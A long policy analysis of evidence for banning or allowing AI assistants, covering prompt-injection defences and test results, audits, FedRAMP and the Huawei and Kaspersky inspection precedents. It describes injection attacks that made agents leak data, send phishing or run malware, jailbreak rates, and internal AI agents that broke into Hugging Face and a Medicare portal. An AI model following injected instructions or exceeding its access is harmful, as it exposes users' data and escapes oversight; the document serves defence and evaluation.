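Filters are separate programs that look for injected text coming in or dangerous actions going out. Anthropic argues that an attack on its newer products must get past both kinds. If each kind misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they would miss 1%. But the misses may overlap. Against the stronger coding attacker, Anthropic's filters for incoming text removed about 80% of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about 19% of those on Sonnet 5 (with extended reasoning on). Most of the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 evidently got past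 the filters too.

Ordinary software enforces limits on access, so an agent without permission to send email can't send any, whatever it has read. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested such limits on a system of six cooperating agents. Giving each agent only the tools for its own role completely stopped attackers from using one agent's permissions through another. Together with three other defences, this reduced the overall success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%.

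The guarantee covers only the routes someone has thought to close. According to SuperAlign, PromptArmor's researchers showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, send private data through a connection on its approved list.

How well human approval works depends on how closely people read the requests. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url feature looks for attempts to send data from a conversation to an outsider, then either blocks them or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation. This works well when requests are rare and clear, but an officer who has to approve fifty actions a day will probably stop reading them. In Claude Code, an automatic check has replaced such requests by default since mid-August.

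### Whether injection can be removed or only contained

Many specialists doubt that anyone will eliminate prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be fully preventable, because models don't separate instructions from data. Researchers quoted by Willison (2026) expect defence to remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models can truly distinguish who is speaking in each part of the text.

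Other researchers accept this about models and try to build systems that stay safe even if the model is fooled. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of three risky properties in one session, much like Willison's three, and requires human supervision if it needs all of them (AgentWiki gives a summary). CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further. Suppose an officer asks an agent to find the auditor's latest email and send the budget to the address in it:

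1. One model sees only the officer's request and writes a short program for the task: find the email, extract the address, send the budget.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can't make it do anything else.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before sending, the software checks a rule, for example that the budget may go only to known addresses. If the address breaks the rule, the software stops or asks the officer.

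An attacker's email can't add a step to the program. It can still supply a wrong address, but the rule should catch that. The email could also make a summary false, because the design controls actions but doesn't check whether what a model writes is true. The design suits tasks that someone can plan in advance, but it is awkward for a request like "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the agent must read the emails to know what to do.

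The design may reduce usefulness only modestly. A version for teams of agents, by James Peters-Gill and colleagues, had a 0% attack success rate on a benchmark related to AgentDojo, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark*. On a separate benchmark, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a system with safeguards on each agent. This 0% is more convincing than the one for Claude Code, because the design gives a reason to expect it. It still depends on correct software and well-chosen rules, many of which an institution would have to write itself.

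The pessimists are probably right that models will remain vulnerable to prompt injection, but the designers are probably right that the system around a model can still guarantee some protection. An institution then has to choose how much freedom to give an agent, because each exception to the system's rules weakens that guarantee.

### Which bans the tests support

An institution can work out much of its exposure from what an assistant can reach, before it looks at any success rate.

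| Assistant | Private data it can reach | Untrusted content it reads | Way to send data out | Likely worst result of an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | What the user types or uploads | What the user pastes in | None, if the software blocks outside links and images | A misleading answer |
| Chatbot with web search | The same | Web pages | Search queries | Part of the chat leaks |
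| Assistant that searches email and files | Everything the user can open | Incoming email | None intended, but EchoLeak found one | A misleading summary, or a leak if there is a flaw |
| Agent that reads and sends email | Everything the user can open | Incoming email | Email | Files go to the attacker |

Prompt injection is a poor reason to ban the chatbot in the first row, even if attacks on agents often succeed. An institution may still have good reasons to ban it that concern the supplier's storage or contract. The US Senate's version of Copilot, which doesn't search email on its own, is similar to the systems in the first two rows.

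In the earlier example, a ban was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a serious leak was above 12%. If each injected email sent to the agent in the last row had a 1% chance of causing such a leak, 13 independent attempts a year would push the yearly risk above 12%. At 0.1%, it would take 128. Any office with a public email address could receive either number, though nobody publishes how many such emails offices actually get. Many successful injections would also do little damage.

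The tests therefore support banning agents that read outside email, open private files and send messages without supervision, at least until the supplier can show more than a low score on a fixed list of attacks. They don't support banning every product built on the same model. An institution could let the agent draft replies but not send them, send only to colleagues, or read outside email only in sessions with no access to confidential files. Several banks chose limits like these for their own agents in November 2026. A council with no staff to set up and check such limits has a better case than a bank for banning agents completely, even if both are considering the same product.

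## What audits, authorisations and independent evaluations can prove

A city council can read published attack tests, but it can't inspect Microsoft's data centres or watch OpenAI train a model, so it has to rely on people who can. Accountants, government security reviewers and AI researchers inspect different things about suppliers. An accountant may check who can open the database of customers' chats without testing the assistant with a hostile email.

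### Accountants' reports and management certificates

Large customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on how the supplier protects customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. The supplier describes its system and its controls, such as how it removes access when employees leave, and pays the firm to check them. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add confidentiality, privacy, availability or accurate processing. The supplier also chooses which of its products to include.

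A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor might pick 25 people who left during the year and check how soon each lost access. If two could still log in a month later, the auditor records an exception but may give a favourable opinion overall. Suppliers normally show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, and the public version, SOC 3, leaves out the detailed tests. A council should ask for the type 2 report and read the exceptions, because the badge on the supplier's website doesn't show whether there were any.

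ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how organisations manage AI, requires them to put people in charge, assess the risks and effects of their AI systems, keep records and correct their mistakes. An AI supplier seeking certification pays a certification firm to read its documents, then interview staff and check a sample of its records. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Outsiders can usually see the certificate and its scope but not the auditor's findings. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned this certification.

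Neither kind of audit measures how a model behaves under attack. If a supplier's rules require it to test each model for prompt injection before release, an auditor can confirm that it ran the test, recorded the result and had a manager approve it. But if attackers succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios and the manager accepted the risk, the supplier may still have followed all its rules, and neither standard sets a maximum attack success rate.

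Such audits are better evidence about some of the leaks that have happened. A competent SOC 2 auditor should notice a customer database with no password, like the one DeepSeek left open. The ChatGPT fault that mixed up users' data is harder to catch, because a supplier can test every software change and still miss a rare bug. EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Copilot, is even harder to catch. Microsoft's office cloud had held SOC 2 reports and US government authorisations for years when researchers discovered the attack.

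### A FedRAMP review, step by step

The US government set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to review the same cloud service from scratch. The traditional review works like this:

1. The supplier estimates how much harm a loss of the data would do, and chooses the low, moderate or high level. Moderate requires 323 controls from a government catalogue, and high requires 410.
2. The supplier draws a boundary around the service and writes a plan explaining how it meets each control. The review ignores whatever lies outside the boundary.
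3. An accredited assessment firm, which the supplier pays, tests the controls, scans for known flaws and tries to break in.
4. The supplier lists the faults that remain and says when it will fix them.
5. An official at a federal agency reads the evidence and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk.
6. FedRAMP's staff check the file and add the service to a public list. Other agencies can reuse the file, but each makes its own decision.
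7. The supplier reports the results of new scans every month, and the assessors return every year.

Authorisation often took more than a year. The public list of authorised services gives each service's name, its level and the agencies that use it, but normally only government reviewers can see the authorisation file. A city council can therefore see that an official accepted the remaining risk, but not what the risk was. The official may also have accepted it for a narrower use than the council has in mind.

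In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a faster route to authorisation. It replaces much of the written plan with automated checks of the supplier's systems, and suppliers no longer need to find an agency to sponsor them. FedRAMP first ran a pilot for low-impact services, then started one for moderate-impact services in late 2025 that continued into 2026.

FedRAMP also said in August 2025 that it would prioritise AI assistants for everyday office work. To qualify, a supplier had to offer features that businesses expect, such as central control of accounts and protection against mixing agencies' data with other customers'. This shortens the wait for AI products but doesn't add a test of the model. The attempted break-in at step three usually uses older methods, such as tricking the supplier's staff or crossing from one customer's account into another's. An assessor could also try prompt injection,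 but the controls include no pass mark for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the catalogue, began adapting the controls for AI systems, including agents, in 2025.

### When the supplier changes the model

A FedRAMP authorisation applies to a service and not to one version of its model. Under the older rules, a supplier needed the agency's approval before any significant change. Rules that FedRAMP introduced in 2025 let suppliers make most changes without asking, and sort them by how much notice they require:

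- Routine changes, such as ordinary security patches, need no special notice.
- Adaptive changes, which alter the service moderately, require notice within ten working days after the supplier finishes.
- Transformative changes require notice at least 30 working days before the supplier starts. One of FedRAMP's examples is a new AI feature that handles agencies' data in a different way.

Replacing one model with a newer one on the same servers would probably count as adaptive, so an agency could learn of the new model after its staff had begun using it. Telling agencies afterwards is reasonable for most software, because waiting for approval delays security fixes. It is riskier for an assistant, because two models from the same company can differ widely in how often injections succeed, as Anthropic found in its own tests.

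The rules work better when a change affects where data go. The lack of FedRAMP certification, for example, has kept Anthropic's models out of Microsoft's government clouds. A government customer is therefore much better protected against a new company quietly receiving its data than against the same company quietly supplying a model that is easier to trick.

Ordinary employers have a similar problem with software they approved before it contained an AI assistant, because even a thorough review would not have covered the assistant. In their interviews with Australian infrastructure operators, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identified AI features inside existing products as a source of risk that nobody had assessed.

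### The US military's levels

The Pentagon adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews the service and gives it a provisional authorisation at one of four levels. The military office that wants the service then makes its own decision about whether to use it.

| Level | Data | Main extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity information | None beyond FedRAMP's moderate level |
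| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records | Additional controls and a protected connection to military networks |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Separation from customers outside the federal government |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Separate facilities on a classified network |

The levels measure how much damage a loss of the data would do. A model will write the same summaries and follow the same injected instructions at level 5 as at level 2. Level 5 can still limit the harm, because a hijacked agent on a closed network has fewer places to send a file. The Pentagon has said that the tools on its GenAI.mil platform meet level 5. That is good evidence about the platform's data protection, but a council using the commercial version of Gemini or ChatGPT would get neither the separation nor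 the closed network.

### What the government's tests of DeepSeek found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests how models behave. In September 2025 it published a government-funded evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so its findings apply to the models, not to DeepSeek's app or its servers in China.

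In the test most relevant to an office, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and placed malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over the user's login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On software engineering and cybersecurity tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best.

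The jailbreaking result matters little to a council whose staff don't want to make malicious requests. The hijacking result matters a lot if the council wants an agent that reads outside email, but not if staff use a local copy as a chatbot with no tools. CAISI's evidence supports part of the later federal order against DeepSeek, because it shows a security weakness that remains when an agency runs the models on its own machines. However, CAISI did not report finding malware in the models.

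Eric Hartford, a developer who modifies open models, criticised the evaluation as a security scare, arguing that it had found no backdoor and no hidden transmission of data. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The tests can't show that, because they compared models from one Chinese company with models from two American ones. Results on injection tests vary widely between suppliers, and a cheap American model might have done badly too. Lutnick's use of the results doesn't make them wrong, and other researchers can check them because anyone can download the same models.

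The results are also getting old. In May 2026 CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, mainly on ability and cost, and estimated that its abilities were about eight months behind those of the leading American models. The factor of 12 describes a model from May 2025, and a buyer shouldn't assume that it holds for V4 Pro.

CAISI has also tested American products, with their makers' cooperation. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with an injection could have taken control of the agent's computer and acted as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. A SOC 2 audit probably wouldn't have found them. But the public knows about this test because OpenAI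 chose to describe it, so outsiders can't tell how many other products CAISI has examined or what it found.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Outside researchers have usually tested a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that this is too late. Some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Testing the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

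In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic gave details the next month in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's main partner is METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside large banks.

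In November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment.

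The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and some of the terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | First assessment took eleven weeks | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
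| Access | Internal tools, staff and unpublished data | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Two reports, with limits on using conversations with staff |

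Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce may similarly explain how restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The restriction on internal-only models matters because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one OpenAI used only internally. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

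### The first results from Anthropic

METR published its first large assessment under the new arrangement on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic since August and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessment covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which a council has little reason to ask about, so it is more useful as a trial of the method.

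In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. The report discloses this and lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. Once METR's staff could see more confidential information, Anthropic had more to redact. Deeper access may therefore make an evaluator's conclusion more reliable but harder for readers to check.

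METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably have left this out. This is only one case, though, and METR still agreed with Anthropic on the larger question of catastrophic risk.

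### Whether OpenAI's programme is too narrow

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees matter because they "tell you what you're missing." If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

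OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. The critics are right that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. But a pilot of a few weeks can still find something, as METR's and Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI suggests. OpenAI also had no legal duty to invite anyone.

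The subject of OpenAI's first assessments limits their usefulness to a council more than their length does. The assessments concern how models behave during training and internal use, and whether the company would notice misbehaviour. The findings could help a council judge an agent that acts on its own, since the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one. They won't cover where ChatGPT stores employees' chats, who can read them, or how often a prompt injection sent by email succeeds against the product on sale.

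### The White House Accord's deadlines

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety. The Accord originally had no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed some on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

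| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, as an aim rather than a firm promise, had independent board members check its compliance |

None of these deadlines had passed by 6 December. Anthropic and OpenAI seem closest to meeting the commitment on auditors. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access, and described the commitment as covering "auditors or evaluators". Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's four agreements plausibly satisfy it too. Whether either company meets it depends on what the White House means by an auditor. An auditor normally checks a company against a fixed list of requirements, whereas METR and Transluce are unpaid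 researchers with a few chosen questions.

The Accord doesn't supply such a list. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies will have "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each will write its own. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They address the summer's break-ins fairly directly, but leave out most of the worries about data that led institutions to ban assistants. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the commitments remain voluntary.

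Microsoft is not one of the Accord's six signatories. Even if all six met every deadline, a council considering Copilot would learn from the Accord only about the companies that make some of Copilot's models.

### Who pays the auditor

Suppliers pay for SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates and FedRAMP assessments, and they choose the firms that do the work. An auditor known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

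An auditor's strictness can determine whether a buyer should ban a product. Suppose again that a council thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is unsafe, and should ban it if the chance is above 23%. A strict auditor passes 95% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones. If the product passes, the council should lower its estimate to about 12% and allow it. A lenient auditor passes every safe product and 80% of unsafe ones. A pass from this auditor should lower the estimate only to about 26%, so the council should keep the ban, even though the two auditors' certificates might look identical.

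The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution auditing. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The bias in SOC 2 reports is probably smaller, because accounting firms need licences and can be sued by clients, so they have more to lose than Gujarat's auditors did, but nobody has run a similar experiment on them.

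METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies they assess, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still depend on those companies for access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it relies on good working relationships with companies and that this influenced how it designed the process. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity.

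Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR also discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and the rules for accountants would probably bar some of them from the work. A month after Gyges wrote this, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings. This addressed one problem, but it didn't give METR any power to stay if Anthropic changes its mind. Anthropic's comparison of METR with government bank examiners is too generous, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

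Anthropic's other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, could have a different conflict of interest, a financial one. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damaging finding about a popular model could hurt its sales. Anthropic's stated criteria for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but that is a fairly weak test of independence.

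Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such a proposal would need a common fund, auditors whom the company doesn't choose, and someone to recheck a sample of their work. OpenAI has instead included rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to discount a report, but it doesn't change the auditor's incentives.

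### Narrow questions and old answers

Even an independent auditor needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. For example, a company may report a good score on an alignment benchmark when training has only taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra is writing about the danger of humans losing control of AI, where the science is young. The objection is weaker for data handling, where an auditor can already check a claim such as "We delete chats after 30 days".

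Tests of the model alone can also fail to show what the whole product can do. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that the software around an agent can change what the agent can do, so evaluators should test them together, EconoTimes reported. She added that this is still expensive and that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

All of this evidence goes out of date. Suppose a SOC 2 report on Copilot covered the year to 30 June 2026 and a council read it that December. The auditor would not have examined a change Microsoft made in July, when it began letting requests go to OpenAI's own infrastructure unless an administrator objected. Suppliers often fill such gaps with a letter stating that nothing important has changed since the audit. The supplier's managers write this letter, so it provides no assurance in the sense used here.

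The usual answer to this problem is continuous monitoring, as FedRAMP does with monthly scans. A supplier could monitor prompt injection in a similar way by rerunning the same attacks whenever it updated a model and letting an outside firm see the results. This would catch an update that made the assistant weaker against known attacks, but it would not detect new kinds of attack.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors state how much certainty their work provides, using a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, outsiders audit a company's systems for a limited time with limited access. At the highest, they verify its claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Buyers could then tell a brief review from a deep one without reading either, much as they can with type 1 and type 2 SOC 2 reports. But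 buyers who see only the level may not know what was audited. A council could learn that an audit gave high assurance about how a company trains its models and still not know who can read the council's chats.

No supplier's certificate covers what employees do with other tools. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that staff who use unapproved AI bypass their organisation's checks, so the organisation can look compliant while lacking the records to prove that it is in control.

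## Which evidence could lift which ban

Years before anyone banned ChatGPT, two technology companies tried to overcome governments' distrust by letting outsiders inspect their products. The inspections helped Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, stay in British networks for a decade, but it then lost its place in the newest networks. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its code to inspection after a US ban, but the US government later imposed a wider one.

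### Huawei's inspection centre

Britain allowed phone and broadband companies to use Huawei's equipment partly because specialists could take it apart first, at a centre that opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products it examined. The centre's staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. When they found a fault, they normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time.

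An Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the centre every year. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering. The arrangement avoided one weakness of ordinary security audits, in which the supplier chooses what the inspectors look at.

The board's conclusions became less favourable over time. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) found that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* gave "only limited assurance" of this for 2017–18. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) gave no greater assurance for 2019, when inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment and Huawei's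 repair introduced another major fault.

The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. It also thought the inspections were working, since they had uncovered the faults and Britain now understood them well enough to manage them. In January 2020 the government therefore decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the part of the 5G network that connects phones to masts, while keeping it out of the more sensitive core.

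That May, the US tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer get chips of its own design if their makers used American technology. The NCSC saw two problems for the inspections. The centre was legally part of Huawei's British company, so the sanctions could stop Huawei from sending it equipment and designs. Huawei would also have to rebuild its products around different chips, perhaps using untested tools. The NCSC thought gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and might be impossible.

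In July 2020, UK ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered phone companies to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). That November, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company. This dealt with the first problem but not the second.

The removal order is therefore weak evidence about the equipment the centre had already inspected. The NCSC had thought that equipment manageable six months earlier, but it doubted whether inspectors could keep up with whatever Huawei built next. American pressure may also have influenced ministers. The NCSC expected the US to keep tightening the sanctions until they worked.

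### Kaspersky's code reviews

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered US civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software. The DHS directive, *BOD 17-01*, gave them 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it. Congress passed a broader ban in November, and it became law in December.

DHS was concerned about ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence agencies, and about Russian laws that could force the company to help those agencies. It also pointed out that any antivirus program has broad access to the computer it protects. In its lawsuit against the ban, Kaspersky Lab noted that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

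Kaspersky lost its challenge to the ban. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Tatel (2018) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the government did not have to wait for provable harm. According to Courthouse News, he called the ban "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere".

Kaspersky had meanwhile started a campaign to win back trust. In October 2017 it promised an independent review of its source code and three centres where customers and governments could read that code, according to Fortune (2017). By November 2020 it had announced a fifth centre, passed a SOC 2 audit and moved the processing of many customers' data from Russia to Zurich, according to Kaspersky (2020). Kaspersky says visitors to the centres can build the program from the source code and compare it with the one on sale.

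None of this prevented a much wider ban. In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce prohibited Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States, and from updating existing customers' software after 29 September. Its *Final Determination* (2024) explains that the risk depended on whether Russia could use the products to cause harm, not on how well they caught viruses.

Kaspersky had proposed safeguards that January. Commerce rejected them for several reasons:

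- Employees in Russia would still have had access to the company's systems.
- Kaspersky's data security rules were internal policies, which its leaders could change at will.
- The company could harm customers without adding any malicious code, for example by withholding an update or telling hackers which computers had a known weakness.

Kaspersky (2024) replied that it had offered verification by a trusted third party, and that Commerce had relied on "theoretical concerns" instead of evaluating its products. The published decision describes no case in which Russia had misused the software. But reading the code would not have answered Commerce's objections, since even clean code can deliver an update late. Commerce responded to each proposal in detail in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge whether it dismissed a good one.

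### What inspection could settle

The inspectors in Banbury could examine a product as it stood. They could find bugs and check repairs, and by the end of 2019 they had confirmed that the code they had read for eight versions of Huawei's software was the code running in British networks. But they couldn't know what the next version would contain, and inspecting Kaspersky's code couldn't reveal what the Russian government might order.

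Close inspection of one supplier can also make its rivals look better than they are. Britain may have examined Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's, according to *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Other companies' equipment may have had similar faults that nobody had found.

AI assistants are in some ways harder to inspect than antivirus programs. A programmer can read an antivirus program's code and work out what it will do, but can't tell from a language model's weights how it will respond to a hostile email, so inspectors have to test its behaviour. Most assistants also run on the supplier's servers, so a customer can't compare the model it is using with the one the inspectors tested, and the supplier can replace the model overnight.

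In other ways, assistants are easier to deal with than antivirus software, which needs frequent updates from its maker and deep access to the computer. A downloaded language model can run for years without a connection to its maker, and an institution can decide which files an assistant may open.

Assistants are also much cheaper to remove than network equipment. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) reports an estimate that removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from EU networks would cost up to $46 billion, about three times what the European Commission had suggested. The estimate may be high, because it comes from the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, whose members would have to replace the equipment. Even so, a city council could replace an assistant for a tiny fraction of either figure, so a trial is a much smaller commitment.

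### Matching the evidence to the reason

Kaspersky's SOC 2 audit provided real evidence, but not about the US government's concern. The table lists the main reasons for banning AI assistants and the evidence that would address each.

| Reason for the ban | Evidence that would answer it | Who could supply it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown data flows | A full list of the companies and countries that receive data, checked against records of actual traffic | The supplier, an outside auditor, and the institution's own network staff | Accidental copies, and changes made after the check |
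| Retention and training | A contract that limits both, and an audit confirming that deleted chats are gone | The supplier and an auditor | Whether a court will order the supplier to keep chats |
| Prompt injection | Attacks by skilled testers on the whole product, set up as the institution would use it | Independent testers or a government body such as CAISI | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
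| Excessive agent access | Narrow permissions, and tests confirming that ordinary software enforces them | The institution's own security staff or a contractor | Harm the agent could do within its permissions |
| Foreign legal power | A change of owner, or a copy of the model that runs without any connection to the supplier | The supplier's owners, or the institution itself | Harmful behaviour that someone trained into the model |
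| Disagreement over terms of use | A contract that both sides accept, or a new law or court ruling | The two parties, a legislature or a court | Whether either side will demand new terms later |

Many bans have more than one reason, so evidence that addresses only one of them isn't enough to lift the ban. For example, running DeepSeek's model locally would address Virginia's concern about the Chinese government's access to data but not its concern about jailbreaking.

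The institution can produce some of this evidence without the supplier's help. If it worries that an agent can open too many files, it can correct its own permissions and test them. A ban that lasts for years on this ground may reflect a shortage of security staff more than a fault in the product.

### Foreign law and terms of use

Tests are much less useful against the last two reasons in the table. A test measures what a product does now, not what a government could legally require its supplier to do later.

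Moving data abroad helps only if people whom the foreign government can command can no longer reach it. Kaspersky's move to Zurich didn't satisfy the Commerce Department, because the company's engineers in Russia could still change the software. A local copy of DeepSeek's model would give such people less access, but the institution would still have to decide whether to trust each new version before installing it.

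A sale to an owner in another country could also work if the new owner doesn't depend on the old engineers. A change in the foreign law might help too, but a supplier can't promise one. The problem extends beyond China and Russia. A European parliament could have the same objection to an American assistant, because US law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

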